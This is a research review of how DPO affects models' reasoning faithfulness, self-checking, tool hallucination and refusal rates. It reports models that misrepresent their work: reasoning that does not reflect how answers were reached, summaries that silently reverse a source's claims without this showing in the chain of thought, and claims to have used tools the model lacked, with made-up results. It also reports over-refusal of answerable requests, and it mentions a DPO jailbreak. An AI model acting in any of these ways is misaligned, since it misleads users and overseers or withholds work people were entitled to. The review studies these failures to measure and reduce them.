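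## Does DPO make a model's reasoning more faithful or better at catching its own errors?

Even when every step in a chain of thought is grounded, the reasoning may have little to do with the model's answer. A model may also miss its own false steps when it checks its work. Researchers have tried DPO on both problems. They test faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, by changing the reasoning and seeing how that affects the answer. They test error-catching by asking a model to check its own answers.

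### Solving problems and checking answers

Nikazad and Ramanujan trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The first learned from pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The second learned from pairs of checks, each of which works through a problem to judge a candidate answer and ends with PASS or FAIL. The chosen check in each pair is the one with the right verdict. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct wrote all the solutions and checks for 2,000 problems, making up to five attempts at each problem to get both a correct and an incorrect solution.

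In the test, each model solved a problem and then checked its own answer in a separate prompt. That prompt contained the answer but not the reasoning. If a model subtracts wrongly and says that the bridge carried traffic for 78 years, it later sees only "78" and has to work out again whether that is right. The counts in this table follow from the paper's percentages:

| DPO training | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
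|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% of 350 | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 13.4% (39 of 291) |
| On solutions | 86.6% of 350 | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 10.2% (31 of 303) |
| On checks | 83.6% of 250 | 46.3% (19 of 41) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |

Nikazad and Ramanujan describe a trade-off in which training on solutions improves problem-solving and training on checks improves verification. The claim about problem-solving rests on twelve problems. The model trained on solutions was 3.5 points more accurate than the untrained model, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the difference could easily be chance.

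The drop in flagged errors after training on solutions is harder to dismiss, at 23 points with a standard error of about 9. Part of it could arise because a model that learns to solve the easier problems is left with mistakes that are harder to spot. But even if the twelve extra correct answers all replaced errors that the untrained model had flagged, that model would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%, well above the trained model's 45%.

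The model trained on solutions made fewer mistakes but passed more of them. Of the answers it passed, 8.7% were wrong, compared with 7.0% for the untrained model. For the model trained on checks, 9.9% of passed answers were wrong, but its FAIL verdicts were correct 68% of the time, compared with 51% before training.

### A higher threshold or worse judgment?

A model can flag fewer errors because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it now needs more evidence before it writes FAIL. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose the model has some level of suspicion about each answer and writes FAIL when that level passes a threshold. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for wrong and right answers, the distance between the centers of the two curves is

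$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers flagged}) - z(\text{share of correct answers flagged}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves $d'$ alone. For the untrained model, $d'$ is $0.46-(-1.11)=1.57$. It is 1.62 after training on checks and 1.14 after training on solutions.

Training on checks therefore did little except make the model more likely to write PASS. With its threshold set to flag only 4.3% of correct answers, the untrained model would catch about 44% of its errors, almost the same as the trained model's 46%. The training data may explain the shift. Llama solves most GSM8K problems correctly, so PASS was probably the right verdict in most training pairs, and a model can match most of those verdicts by favoring PASS. The paper doesn't report how many pairs had each verdict, but training on equal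 numbers of PASS and FAIL would be a simple test of this explanation.

Training on solutions seems to have made the model worse at telling errors from correct work. With its original $d'$, it would have caught about 62% of errors at its current false-alarm rate, but it caught 45%. The sample contained few errors, however, so the 0.43 drop in $d'$ has a standard error of almost 0.3, and a shift in the threshold could still explain much of the result.

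Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that DPO makes models more confident in their outputs. They propose using one model to solve problems and the other to check them, but they didn't test the combination. The model without DPO might be the better checker if missed errors have serious consequences. It would also be easy to use, because they trained only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), which a developer can switch off before the check.

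The experiment used ordinary chat models that wrote short solutions. It doesn't test how well a reasoning model catches errors midway through its chain of thought, with its earlier steps in view.

### The Utrecht comparison of DPO and GRPO

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, set out to compare how the two methods affect faithfulness. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K and tested them on 200 questions. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, they conclude that GRPO produced more faithful reasoning:

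| Measure | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Accuracy by majority vote over several samples | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Entailment | 0.314 | 0.491 |
| Judge's score | 0.576 | 0.748 |

Accuracy differs by three questions. The other two gaps are much larger, but neither measure tests faithfulness. The entailment score is based on whether the model's reasoning implies the dataset's reference solution, so it measures agreement with someone else's reasoning. A correct solution that uses a different method could score badly. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, rates how coherent and correct the reasoning is, but correct reasoning can still be unfaithful.

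The comparison also varies more than the training method. DPO trained for three epochs on about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs. GRPO trained for one epoch on a similar number of questions, with rewards for the right number, numerical consistency and the use of tags around the reasoning and the solution. It also included a short round of SFT on about 80 examples to teach those tags. Better-structured solutions might therefore come from the rewards or the format training. A DPO run on pairs ranked by the same rewards would be a fairer comparison.

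Nor did the Utrecht team report scores for the untrained models. Qwen's own technical report gives about 73%, 87%, 92% and 95% for these models on GSM8K, from smallest to largest. All eight trained models fall far below that:

| Parameters | DPO | GRPO | Qwen's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% | 87% |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% | 92% |
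| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% | 95% |

Differences in test conditions are too small to explain why a model that normally solves 87% of the problems solved only 5.5%. Either training damaged the models or the scoring missed many correct answers, for example because they lacked the expected tags. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the collapse at 3 billion parameters to using the same settings for every size. The paper's claim that DPO gives "steadier improvements" is unsupported without scores from before training, and the published scores suggest there were no improvements.

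### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Suppose a model writes that a bridge's plaque gives the years 1894 and 1962, so the bridge carried traffic for 68 years. A researcher changes 1962 to 1972 in the chain of thought and lets the model continue. The model's answer depended on the written date if it now answers 78, but not if it still answers 68.

The model may be getting its answer from the photograph. If it rereads the plaque, sees that 1972 is wrong and answers 68, it has caught an error, which is what a developer trying to reduce hallucinations wants. But the test counts this as unfaithful. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with GPT-4 in *Making Reasoning Matter*. When they gave models altered reasoning for grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 56 points for ChatGPT but only 21 for GPT-4, which often treated the altered steps as mistakes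 and went on to reason correctly.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three properties. A chain of thought is sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer, complete if the prompt adds nothing relevant beyond it, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Altering a step tests only necessity. If the user adds "I think it was Orr" and the model follows the hint without mentioning it, the chain is incomplete. A chain can pass one test and fail the other. When hints changed the answers of two open models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 only 54%. Jia and colleagues then train for faithfulness with online reinforcement learning, not DPO.

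### FRODO

Paul and colleagues built FRODO, an early attempt to use DPO to make reasoning more faithful. One small model writes a chain of thought, and a second small model reads it and gives the answer. DPO trains only the first model, to prefer correct chains to irrelevant ones and to "counterfactual" ones that would lead to a different answer. GPT-3 supplied the correct chains. The second model learns from three other losses. One rewards the right answer after a correct chain, another rewards the corresponding wrong answer after a counterfactual chain, and the third separates the right answer's score after a correct chain from its score after a counterfactual one.

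The team tested the reader by giving it chains written by GPT-4 and measuring how many points of accuracy it lost when a counterfactual chain replaced the proper one. A bigger loss means the answer depends more on the chain.

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| SFT on chains and answers | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
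| FRODO without the separating loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

These results are good evidence that a model can learn to rely on a chain of thought, but they don't show that DPO teaches this. GPT-4 wrote the test chains, so the model that DPO had trained to write chains wasn't used. The counterfactual loss helped most, which is unsurprising because it trains the behavior that the test measures.

Removing DPO lowered the accuracy of a 770-million-parameter version of FRODO by just under two points on average across four datasets. Paul and colleagues also read 100 reasoning chains each from models trained with DPO and with SFT. On QuaRel, 77% of the DPO chains were relevant to the question, compared with 74% of the SFT chains, a difference of three chains. On OpenBookQA, the figures were 59% and 54%, a difference of five chains. They report that FRODO's chains also made it easier for a separate model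 to predict FRODO's answers, and they credit DPO for this, but that comparison changed the whole system, so it doesn't isolate DPO's effect.

The paper's survey of existing models suggests that preference training may make a model's answers depend less on its written reasoning, but the results are inconsistent. When given altered reasoning chains for mathematics problems, the base version of Llama-2-7B lost 27.5 points of accuracy, while its chat version, trained with human feedback, lost only 1.4. ChatGPT, which also had such training, lost 58 points with the same chains.

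### Using the faithfulness test to choose the pairs

A more direct approach is to sample many chains, score each with a faithfulness test, and train the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, did this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 40 chains and paired the best-scoring with the worst-scoring. They ran the training separately for each faithfulness test and checked whether the gains carried over to the other tests.

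Three of the tests damage the chain by cutting off its end, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue, or replacing the whole chain with dots. They then measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. A fourth rewords the chain, which should change nothing. The fifth, called "unlearning", trains the model to forget the content of one step at a time and records the share of steps for which the answer changes. It takes about 20 minutes per question on one processor, while the simplest test takes a fraction of a second.

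DPO raised the score on the test it trained for in 29 of 30 cases, and SFT on the best-scoring chains did so in 26 of 30. The average gain over all tests was also larger with DPO. These are the results for DPO with Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The first three columns of scores give the fall in the original answer's probability, in percentage points, and the last is the unlearning score in percent:

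| Test used to choose pairs | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Dots | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 12.1 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Chain cut short | 14.8 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 28.8 |
| Mistake inserted | 11.9 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 23.5 |
| Dots | 16.7 | 13.8 | 17.9 | 24.0 |
| Unlearning | 13.9 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 29.8 |

Training against inserted mistakes doubled the score on the inserted-mistake test but barely changed the other scores. Even then, a mistake in the chain lowered the original answer's probability by only 19 points, so the model usually still gave the same answer. Across all the experiments, choosing preference pairs by unlearning generalized most reliably. Training against inserted mistakes often made models less stable when the chain was merely reworded, perhaps because they had become sensitive to any change.

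With DPO, accuracy rose by an average of 6.3 points on OpenBookQA and stayed level on a harder set of logic questions. One of the paper's examples suggests where some of the gain comes from. When asked for a good strategy to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip, but its reasoning chain described spas as mostly about beauty and stress relief. After training, its chain supported its choice by citing the given fact that rest is good for health.

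The scoring may also favor confidence. An answer with a probability of 40% can lose at most 40 points when the chain is damaged, while one at 95% can lose 95. Choosing the chains with the biggest losses therefore tends to select those that leave the model most confident in its answer, whether or not the answer is right. This could strengthen the overconfidence that Nikazad and Ramanujan suspect. Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained models caught their own errors. They also left out tests that plant a hint, because the results depend on how one judges whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

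### FRIT and the price of depending on every step

FRIT (Faithful Reasoning via Intervention Training), from September 2025, replaced individual steps in a model's own reasoning chains to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, then trained the model on them with DPO. It reported that on GSM8K, faithfulness rose by 3.4 percentage points and accuracy by 7.6 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

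Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) have since revised the method in *LIFT*, which drops the preference pairs. *LIFT* replaces a reasoning step with an unrelated fact on a similar subject, lets the model continue, and measures how much the log-probability of the original answer drops. It then fine-tunes the model on the altered chains in which the drop was large, and adds a second term that rewards correct answers.

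Training without that second term produced the most faithful but least accurate models. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's average score was 3.14, meaning that a swapped step typically made the original answer about 23 times less likely, but the model solved only 39% of the problems. With the term at full weight, the score fell to 1.33 and accuracy rose to 87%. The altered chains build on false or irrelevant statements, so a model trained on them may learn to follow a false step instead of catching it. Swaroop and colleagues didn't measure hallucination. The trade-off may be milder with DPO, which trains a model away from some chains as well as toward others.

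### Teaching a model to follow corrections

Sometimes a model should follow a changed step, as when a teacher corrects one line of a grading rubric and wants the grade to change. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure, such as a rubric or a checklist, into the final answer. Exactly one answer therefore follows from the structure after any edit. They used DPO to train two models on edited examples. The chosen response followed the edit, and the rejected one kept the original answer.

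The table gives the percentage of cases, before and after DPO, in which a model's answer matched its own structure, and in which it matched both that structure and the edited one:

| Model | Task | Matched its own structure | Also followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | Chemistry grading | 63 → 86 | 52 → 73 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Fact-checking | 72 → 93 | 31 → 29 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Checking claims about tables | 28 → 33 | 19 → 26 |
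| Qwen-3 8B | Tracing computer code | 55 → 60 | 30 → 37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Chemistry grading | 35 → 31 | 27 → 29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Fact-checking | 51 → 50 | 26 → 29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Checking claims about tables | 20 → 22 | 17 → 18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Tracing computer code | 32 → 41 | 22 → 34 |

Somov and colleagues conclude that DPO substantially improves how well models follow edits. However, most of the largest gain, on chemistry grading, came from Qwen adding up its own rubric correctly in the first place. Among the cases in which its grade matched its rubric, Qwen followed the edit 83% of the time before training and 85% after. Code tracing gives better evidence for their conclusion. By the same calculation, Llama's rate rose from 69% to 83% and Qwen's from 55% to 62%.

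On fact-checking, DPO raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92% and made its verdicts match its checklists almost every time. But when someone edited the checklist, the model followed the edit less often than before DPO, relative to how often its verdicts matched unedited checklists. A developer who looked only at accuracy and consistency would have thought the reasoning had become much more faithful. The most likely explanation is that the model determined the verdict first and wrote a checklist to match.

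For tasks like these, an alternative to training is to have the model pass its checklist to a small program that applies the rule. In most cases, this reduced the gap between matching the model's own structure and following edits to below three points.

### Silent changes to a source

DPO on general preference data can also make a model misreport the text it is given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarize 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one contained a claim the models agree with and the other contained its opposite. The researchers counted a summary as accurate if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer.

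For Tulu-3 70B, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, accuracy was 4 points lower on the disputed claims after SFT and 31 points lower after DPO. On safety-related topics such as health misinformation, the SFT model reversed the claim without noting the change in 6% of summaries, and the DPO model did so in 47%. If a document calls a vaccine dangerous, a summary that reports the document as calling it safe misrepresents the document, even if the vaccine is safe.

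Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data marked accurate summaries of harmful claims as rejected. That can't fully explain the wider gap, because DPO also widened it by 11.5 points in a separate training run without safety data.

Reading the chain of thought doesn't reliably reveal these reversals. The team examined the reasoning of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, but not that of the Tulu checkpoints. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its chain of thought most often covered the summary's structure and style and never addressed whether the claim was true.

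## What does a model lose when DPO makes it hallucinate less?

A model can hallucinate less because it has become better at recognizing what it can't do, or because it attempts less. Mask-DPO, for example, roughly halved the number of false claims in biographies but also removed more than a quarter of the true ones. DPO can also make answers less useful or, as in Nikazad and Ramanujan's experiment, result in fewer flagged errors. One of the clearest losses of ability occurred when Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, used DPO to stop a reasoning model from inventing tools. The model became worse at using real ones.

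### Requests that no available tool can fulfill

Their benchmark covers 296 tools, with two requests for each. In the first, the user names a tool but the model has no tools, as in a request to look up the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a restaurant-address tool. In the second, the user describes a task and the model has only an irrelevant tool. For example, the user asks it to run a DNA-analysis script, but its only tool changes a vehicle's route. Annotators removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory.

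DeepSeek-R1 judges the responses and counts one as a hallucination if the model claims to have the missing tool, calls it, uses the irrelevant tool, or answers the question directly. When asked for the restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave an address on "Delicious St" in "Foodville".

A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the team also measured task reward on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that a model can solve by combining the tools it has. They used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool, one that had to think before acting, called ReCall-7B, and one that didn't. They then tried to repair ReCall-7B, first by instructing it not to use tools it didn't have, and then with DPO.

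| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| GRPO with thinking (ReCall-7B) | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with the instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Both GRPO runs used the same data, reward and settings, so Yin and colleagues link the jump to 90.2% to the thinking step. But the model without that step also learned much less. With no tool available, hallucination rose by about 1.1 points per 0.01 of added reward without thinking and 2.4 points with it. Relative to the reward gained, thinking roughly doubled the rise in hallucination, whereas the raw rates suggest a factor of eight.

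Training on mathematics alone, without tools, also raised both hallucination rates, which fits the incentive to guess described earlier. The effect is smaller in large models. With no tool available, DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated in 10.8% of responses and DeepSeek-R1 in 17.6%, while Kimi K2 hallucinated in 1.0% and its thinking version in 4.4%.

### What the DPO repair cost

The DPO data contained two kinds of pairs. When the needed tool was missing, the chosen response admitted this and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it correctly and the rejected one refused. The second kind was meant to keep the model from becoming passive.

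ReCall training raised the model's reward by 0.23, but it also raised the hallucination rate with no tool available by 55.4 points. DPO reversed 34.4 points (62%) of the increase in hallucination and 0.11 (48%) of the gain in reward. With an irrelevant tool available, it reversed 63% of the increase in hallucination. After DPO, the model still invented tools more often than the original Qwen model, but its reward was about 50% higher.

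A developer could get nearly as good a compromise without DPO by sending each request at random to one of two existing models. Sending 52% of requests to ReCall-7B and the rest to the original model would give a reward of 0.34 and a hallucination rate of 64% with no tool, compared with 56% for DPO. Mixing ReCall-7B with the model trained without thinking would give the same reward and a rate of 59%, which is within sampling error of DPO's result. With an irrelevant tool, this second mixture would hallucinate 76% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO.

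### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The abstract of *The Reasoning Trap* states that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but the body is more cautious and calls for further research. Ravikumar (2026) repeats the stronger claim in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, summarizing the result as showing that DPO reduces hallucination only by sacrificing utility.

One DPO run can't support such a general claim, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Its appendix gives the loss function and describes the pairs, but leaves out β, the learning rate, the number of pairs, and the proportion of each kind. Changing any of these might have preserved more of the reward.

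The lost reward is also hard to interpret because Yin and colleagues don't report how often the DPO model refused when it had the right tool. The loss could come from needless refusals or worse tool calls. ReCall training had raised the model's score on BFCL Multi-Turn, an independent test of tool use, from 13.6 to 23.5, but the paper doesn't report its score after DPO.

### How a model learns to refuse too much

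That experiment uses abstention pairs, in which one response declines and the other attempts the task. For questions about a document, the developer marks declining as better if the document lacks the answer. For questions the model must answer from memory, the developer can sample several of its answers and mark declining as better if most of them are wrong. Training on these pairs may cause over-refusal, where the model declines requests it could have fulfilled.

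A simple calculation shows why the balance of pairs matters. Suppose that every prompt allows just two responses, declining and answering, and that the model can't tell which prompts it should decline. Training then changes the log-odds of declining by the same amount $h$ on every prompt. If a share $q$ of the pairs prefers declining, the average DPO loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h),$$

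and it is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)=q$, which gives

$$h=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If there are equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, $h$ is zero and the odds of declining don't change. If declining is the preferred response in 60% of pairs and β is 0.1, the odds of declining grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}\approx 58$. A model that declined 5% of the time before training would then decline 75% of the time. At β = 0.5, the factor is only 2.25, and the model would decline about 11% of the time.

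Real models can partly tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the actual shift should be smaller. Still, the calculation suggests that a modest imbalance in the pairs could account for a large loss of usefulness. The risk is greater because most abstentions are near copies of "I don't have that tool", while correct answers differ from prompt to prompt, so every abstention pair changes the probability of much the same text. Training a preference about refusing can also change responses to prompts that were never in the training data, as *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found for safety refusals.

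DPO can also correct over-refusal that it didn't cause. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), small models told to refuse when the documents were insufficient often refused even when the evidence was there. Without that instruction, they almost always answered. The researchers turned to DPO because neither prompt produced selective refusals. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference training to reduce the over-refusal that SFT on refusals often causes. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, concludes that preference training can reduce over-refusal or cause it, depending partly on whether the data favors abstaining.

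How often a model refuses after DPO also depends on the starting model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested DPO on three models that read images. After training, InternVL3-8B refused 31.1% of the time, InternVL3-2B 40.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 88.7%. The study detected no needless refusals on a control set of ordinary questions. However, some responses both refused and answered, so a high refusal rate didn't guarantee that the model withheld an answer.

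### When a falling hallucination rate means nothing

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about who designed various bridges and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After DPO, its hallucination rate falls to 20% of questions. At least three different changes could produce that figure:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
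| Declines at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Declines mostly hard questions | 45 | 20 | 35 | 69% |
| Declines only questions it would get wrong | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |

In the second row, the hallucination rate has halved only because the model answers half as many questions, so its accuracy on attempted questions hasn't changed. That accuracy isn't enough to judge the third row, where it rises even though the model gives 15 fewer correct answers.

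To rule this out, a study has to report the shares of right, wrong and declined responses before and after training, separately for requests the model can fulfill and requests it can't. Ravikumar recommends scoring the three outcomes separately and also measuring calibration, because common benchmarks give no credit for declining.

A study should also compare the trained model with the original when both decline equally often. One way is to have the original withhold its least confident answers until it declines as often as the trained model. If the original then makes no more errors, DPO has taught the trained model nothing about which questions to decline. For tool use, the equivalent figures are how often the model completes a task when it has the right tool and how often it refuses such a task.

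### Tool training that kept most of the skill

The best counterexample to an unavoidable trade-off comes from Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*. They trained two models to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying that they can't help. They used RPO (reward-aware preference optimization), a relative of DPO. To protect tool use, they added an equal number of pairs in which both responses call a tool but the rejected call has missing or wrong details. The table compares RPO with SFT on the same task:

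| Model | Training | Calls a tool when it has none | Tool-call accuracy | Makes no call when tools are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Baseline | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B | SFT | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B | RPO | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B | Baseline | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B | SFT | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B | RPO | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

The larger model almost stopped inventing tools and lost no accuracy in using real ones. The smaller one lost about four points of accuracy, less than it lost with SFT. But these weren't reasoning models, and the first column comes from a multiple-choice test that records which of four prewritten responses the model assigns the highest probability. The training and test questions also came from the same generation process. The experiment shows that tool hallucination can fall sharply without making a model less accurate with real tools,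 at least if the model hasn't been through reasoning training like ReCall's.

NVIDIA's report on its reasoning model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a DPO experiment closer to the one in *The Reasoning Trap*. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems, producing about 50,000 preference pairs. In some pairs, tools were available and only the correctness of the answer mattered. In others, no tools were available and the rejected response tried to call one. After 50 training steps, the share of responses that called a nonexistent tool fell from 8.33% to 0.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the share fell from 1.25% to zero and accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.6%, a gain of about one problem out of thirty.

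According to the report, 10,000 pairs worked about as well as 50,000. That isn't surprising, because 50 steps of 128 examples cover only 6,400 pairs. More important, these problems can be solved without tools, so instead of calling a tool, the model had to reason rather than decline. NVIDIA reports no results for tasks with tools available, where a loss like ReCall-7B's would show up.

Even an instruction in the prompt can cause this kind of loss. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) studied models that stopped answering ordinary questions when they had a narrow tool. Telling the models to use the tool only when necessary restored most of the answers, but GPT-OSS 20B then used the tool in only 72.4% of the cases that needed it, down from 94.4%.

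### Does the gain survive a change of tools?

*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) introduces Relign, a method that lets a model ask the user for missing details or request different tools instead of making a tool call. SFT first teaches the model these two actions. DPO then trains it to prefer a correct call to either action, and either action to a hallucinated call. This ranking discourages the model from asking for details or other tools when it could make a correct call.

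For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT and DPO together cut the share of tool calls that were hallucinated from 50.8% to 14.6%. SFT alone cut it to 23.4%. DPO alone cut it only to 46.1%, as expected when the reference model rarely abstains. With both, the task completion rate rose from 82.6% to 87.7%, or from 65.3% to 77.2% after subtracting tasks whose outcome depended on a hallucinated call. A general habit of declining is unlikely to explain much of this gain. Such a habit would help on the unsolvable tasks, which made up almost two thirds of the test, but Xu and colleagues report improvements on the solvable tasks too.

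Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found a different drawback when they retested Relign with altered tools. A suitable tool was always available, so the model never needed to decline. With the original tool names, Relign lowered Llama's rate of wrong choices from 22.7% to 14.6%. When they replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under another name, Relign raised the rate from 50.4% to 55.2%. Over six versions of the tools, Relign raised the average error rate from 41.4% to 42.4%, where the rates for two versions also counted wrong arguments. None of the five methods they tested lowered this average.

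Qi and colleagues suggest that models have habits about which tool to call, and that training strengthens these habits. Models often named the same tool repeatedly even when the researchers removed the tool list. But the evidence on transfer is mixed. Xu and colleagues tested Relign on APIBench, a set of tools outside its training data, and it reduced hallucination in all six comparisons while slightly raising accuracy. Qi and colleagues also designed their test to motivate a competing method, and their average weights renamed and standard tools equally, although developers may rarely rename tools.

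### Answering from retrieved documents

The most complete accounts of refusals come from work on retrieval, where a model answers from documents found by a search system. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) introduced Trust-Align, which uses DPO on 19,000 pairs. Some of the rejected responses answer a question when the documents lack the necessary information, and others refuse to answer when the documents contain it.

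One of its tests, ASQA, has 610 answerable questions and 338 unanswerable ones. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. A question can have several correct answers, so the "correct answers" column adds up the fraction of them that each response found. The last column is $d'$, which was used above to measure error-catching and here measures how well the model tells unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

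| Model | Training | Answerable, answered | Unanswerable, answered | Correct answers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT | 450 | 155 | 277 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | 307 | 88 | 194 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT | 481 | 164 | 309 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 543 | 195 | 403 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 489 | 165 | 331 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 416 | 119 | 309 | 0.85 |

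DPO made the 1B and 8B models refuse more questions, but it didn't make them better at telling which ones to refuse. The 1B model ended up refusing half of the answerable questions. The 3B model instead answered more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. On the answerable questions it attempted, the share of available correct answers it gave rose from 64% to 74%. Skipping hard questions can't explain that gain, because the model attempted more of them. The 8B model improved by a similar amount, but it might have done so by skipping harder questions.

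The preference pairs may partly explain the extra refusals. The researchers built them from a set of errors in which answers to unanswerable questions outnumbered needless refusals by about three to two, close to the 60% in the calculation above. The pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model became more willing to answer.

The paper's overall score doesn't show these differences because it averages answer correctness, correct refusals and citation quality. For the 8B model, the score rose from 66.5 to 69.2, and almost all of that gain came from better citations.

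The value of the extra refusals depends on how harmful an unsupported answer is. The 8B model gave about 22 fewer correct answers and 46 fewer unsupported ones, so its refusals are worthwhile if an unsupported answer does at least half as much harm as a correct one does good. The 1B model gave 83 fewer correct answers and 67 fewer unsupported ones, so its refusals are worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

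## Does online reinforcement learning reduce hallucinations more than DPO?

In most published comparisons, models trained with online reinforcement learning hallucinate less than models trained with DPO. But the online runs usually also had a more informative reward, and few studies separate the effect of that reward from the effect of sampling new responses during training.

### What fresh samples can correct

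Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge's designer eight times during one step of GRPO. It answers "Orr" five times, "I don't know" twice and "Holm", the correct answer, once. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the group's average is −0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.71. That gives "Holm" an advantage of 2.1, "I don't know" 0.7 and "Orr" −0.7, so the update makes both "Holm" and "I don't know" more likely. Later in training, the model might answer "Holm" four times and "I don't know" four times. The average reward is then 0.5 and abstaining has an advantage of −1, so the update makes abstaining less likely even though its reward is still 0.

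Preference pairs from a fixed file can't adjust in this way. A pair that ranks "I don't know" above "Orr" still trains the model to abstain after it has begun to answer "Holm". If training moves Orr's probability to a third designer, no pair penalizes the new name, whereas GRPO penalizes it as soon as the model samples it. But GRPO can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples.

DPO can also use fresh samples. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online DPO, in which the responses for new pairs are generated by a copy of the model that is updated to the latest weights every $s$ training steps. With $s=1$, the pairs come from the current model, as GRPO's groups do. Comparing GRPO with ordinary DPO therefore changes both the loss and the age of the data.

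### Equal precision, unequal helpfulness

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, compared online reinforcement learning with DPO on long answers. It first tested existing models on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models had lower factual precision than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B averaged 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B made more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5-32B (27.3 against 21.9), but R1 made fewer than V3 (27.0 against 30.7).

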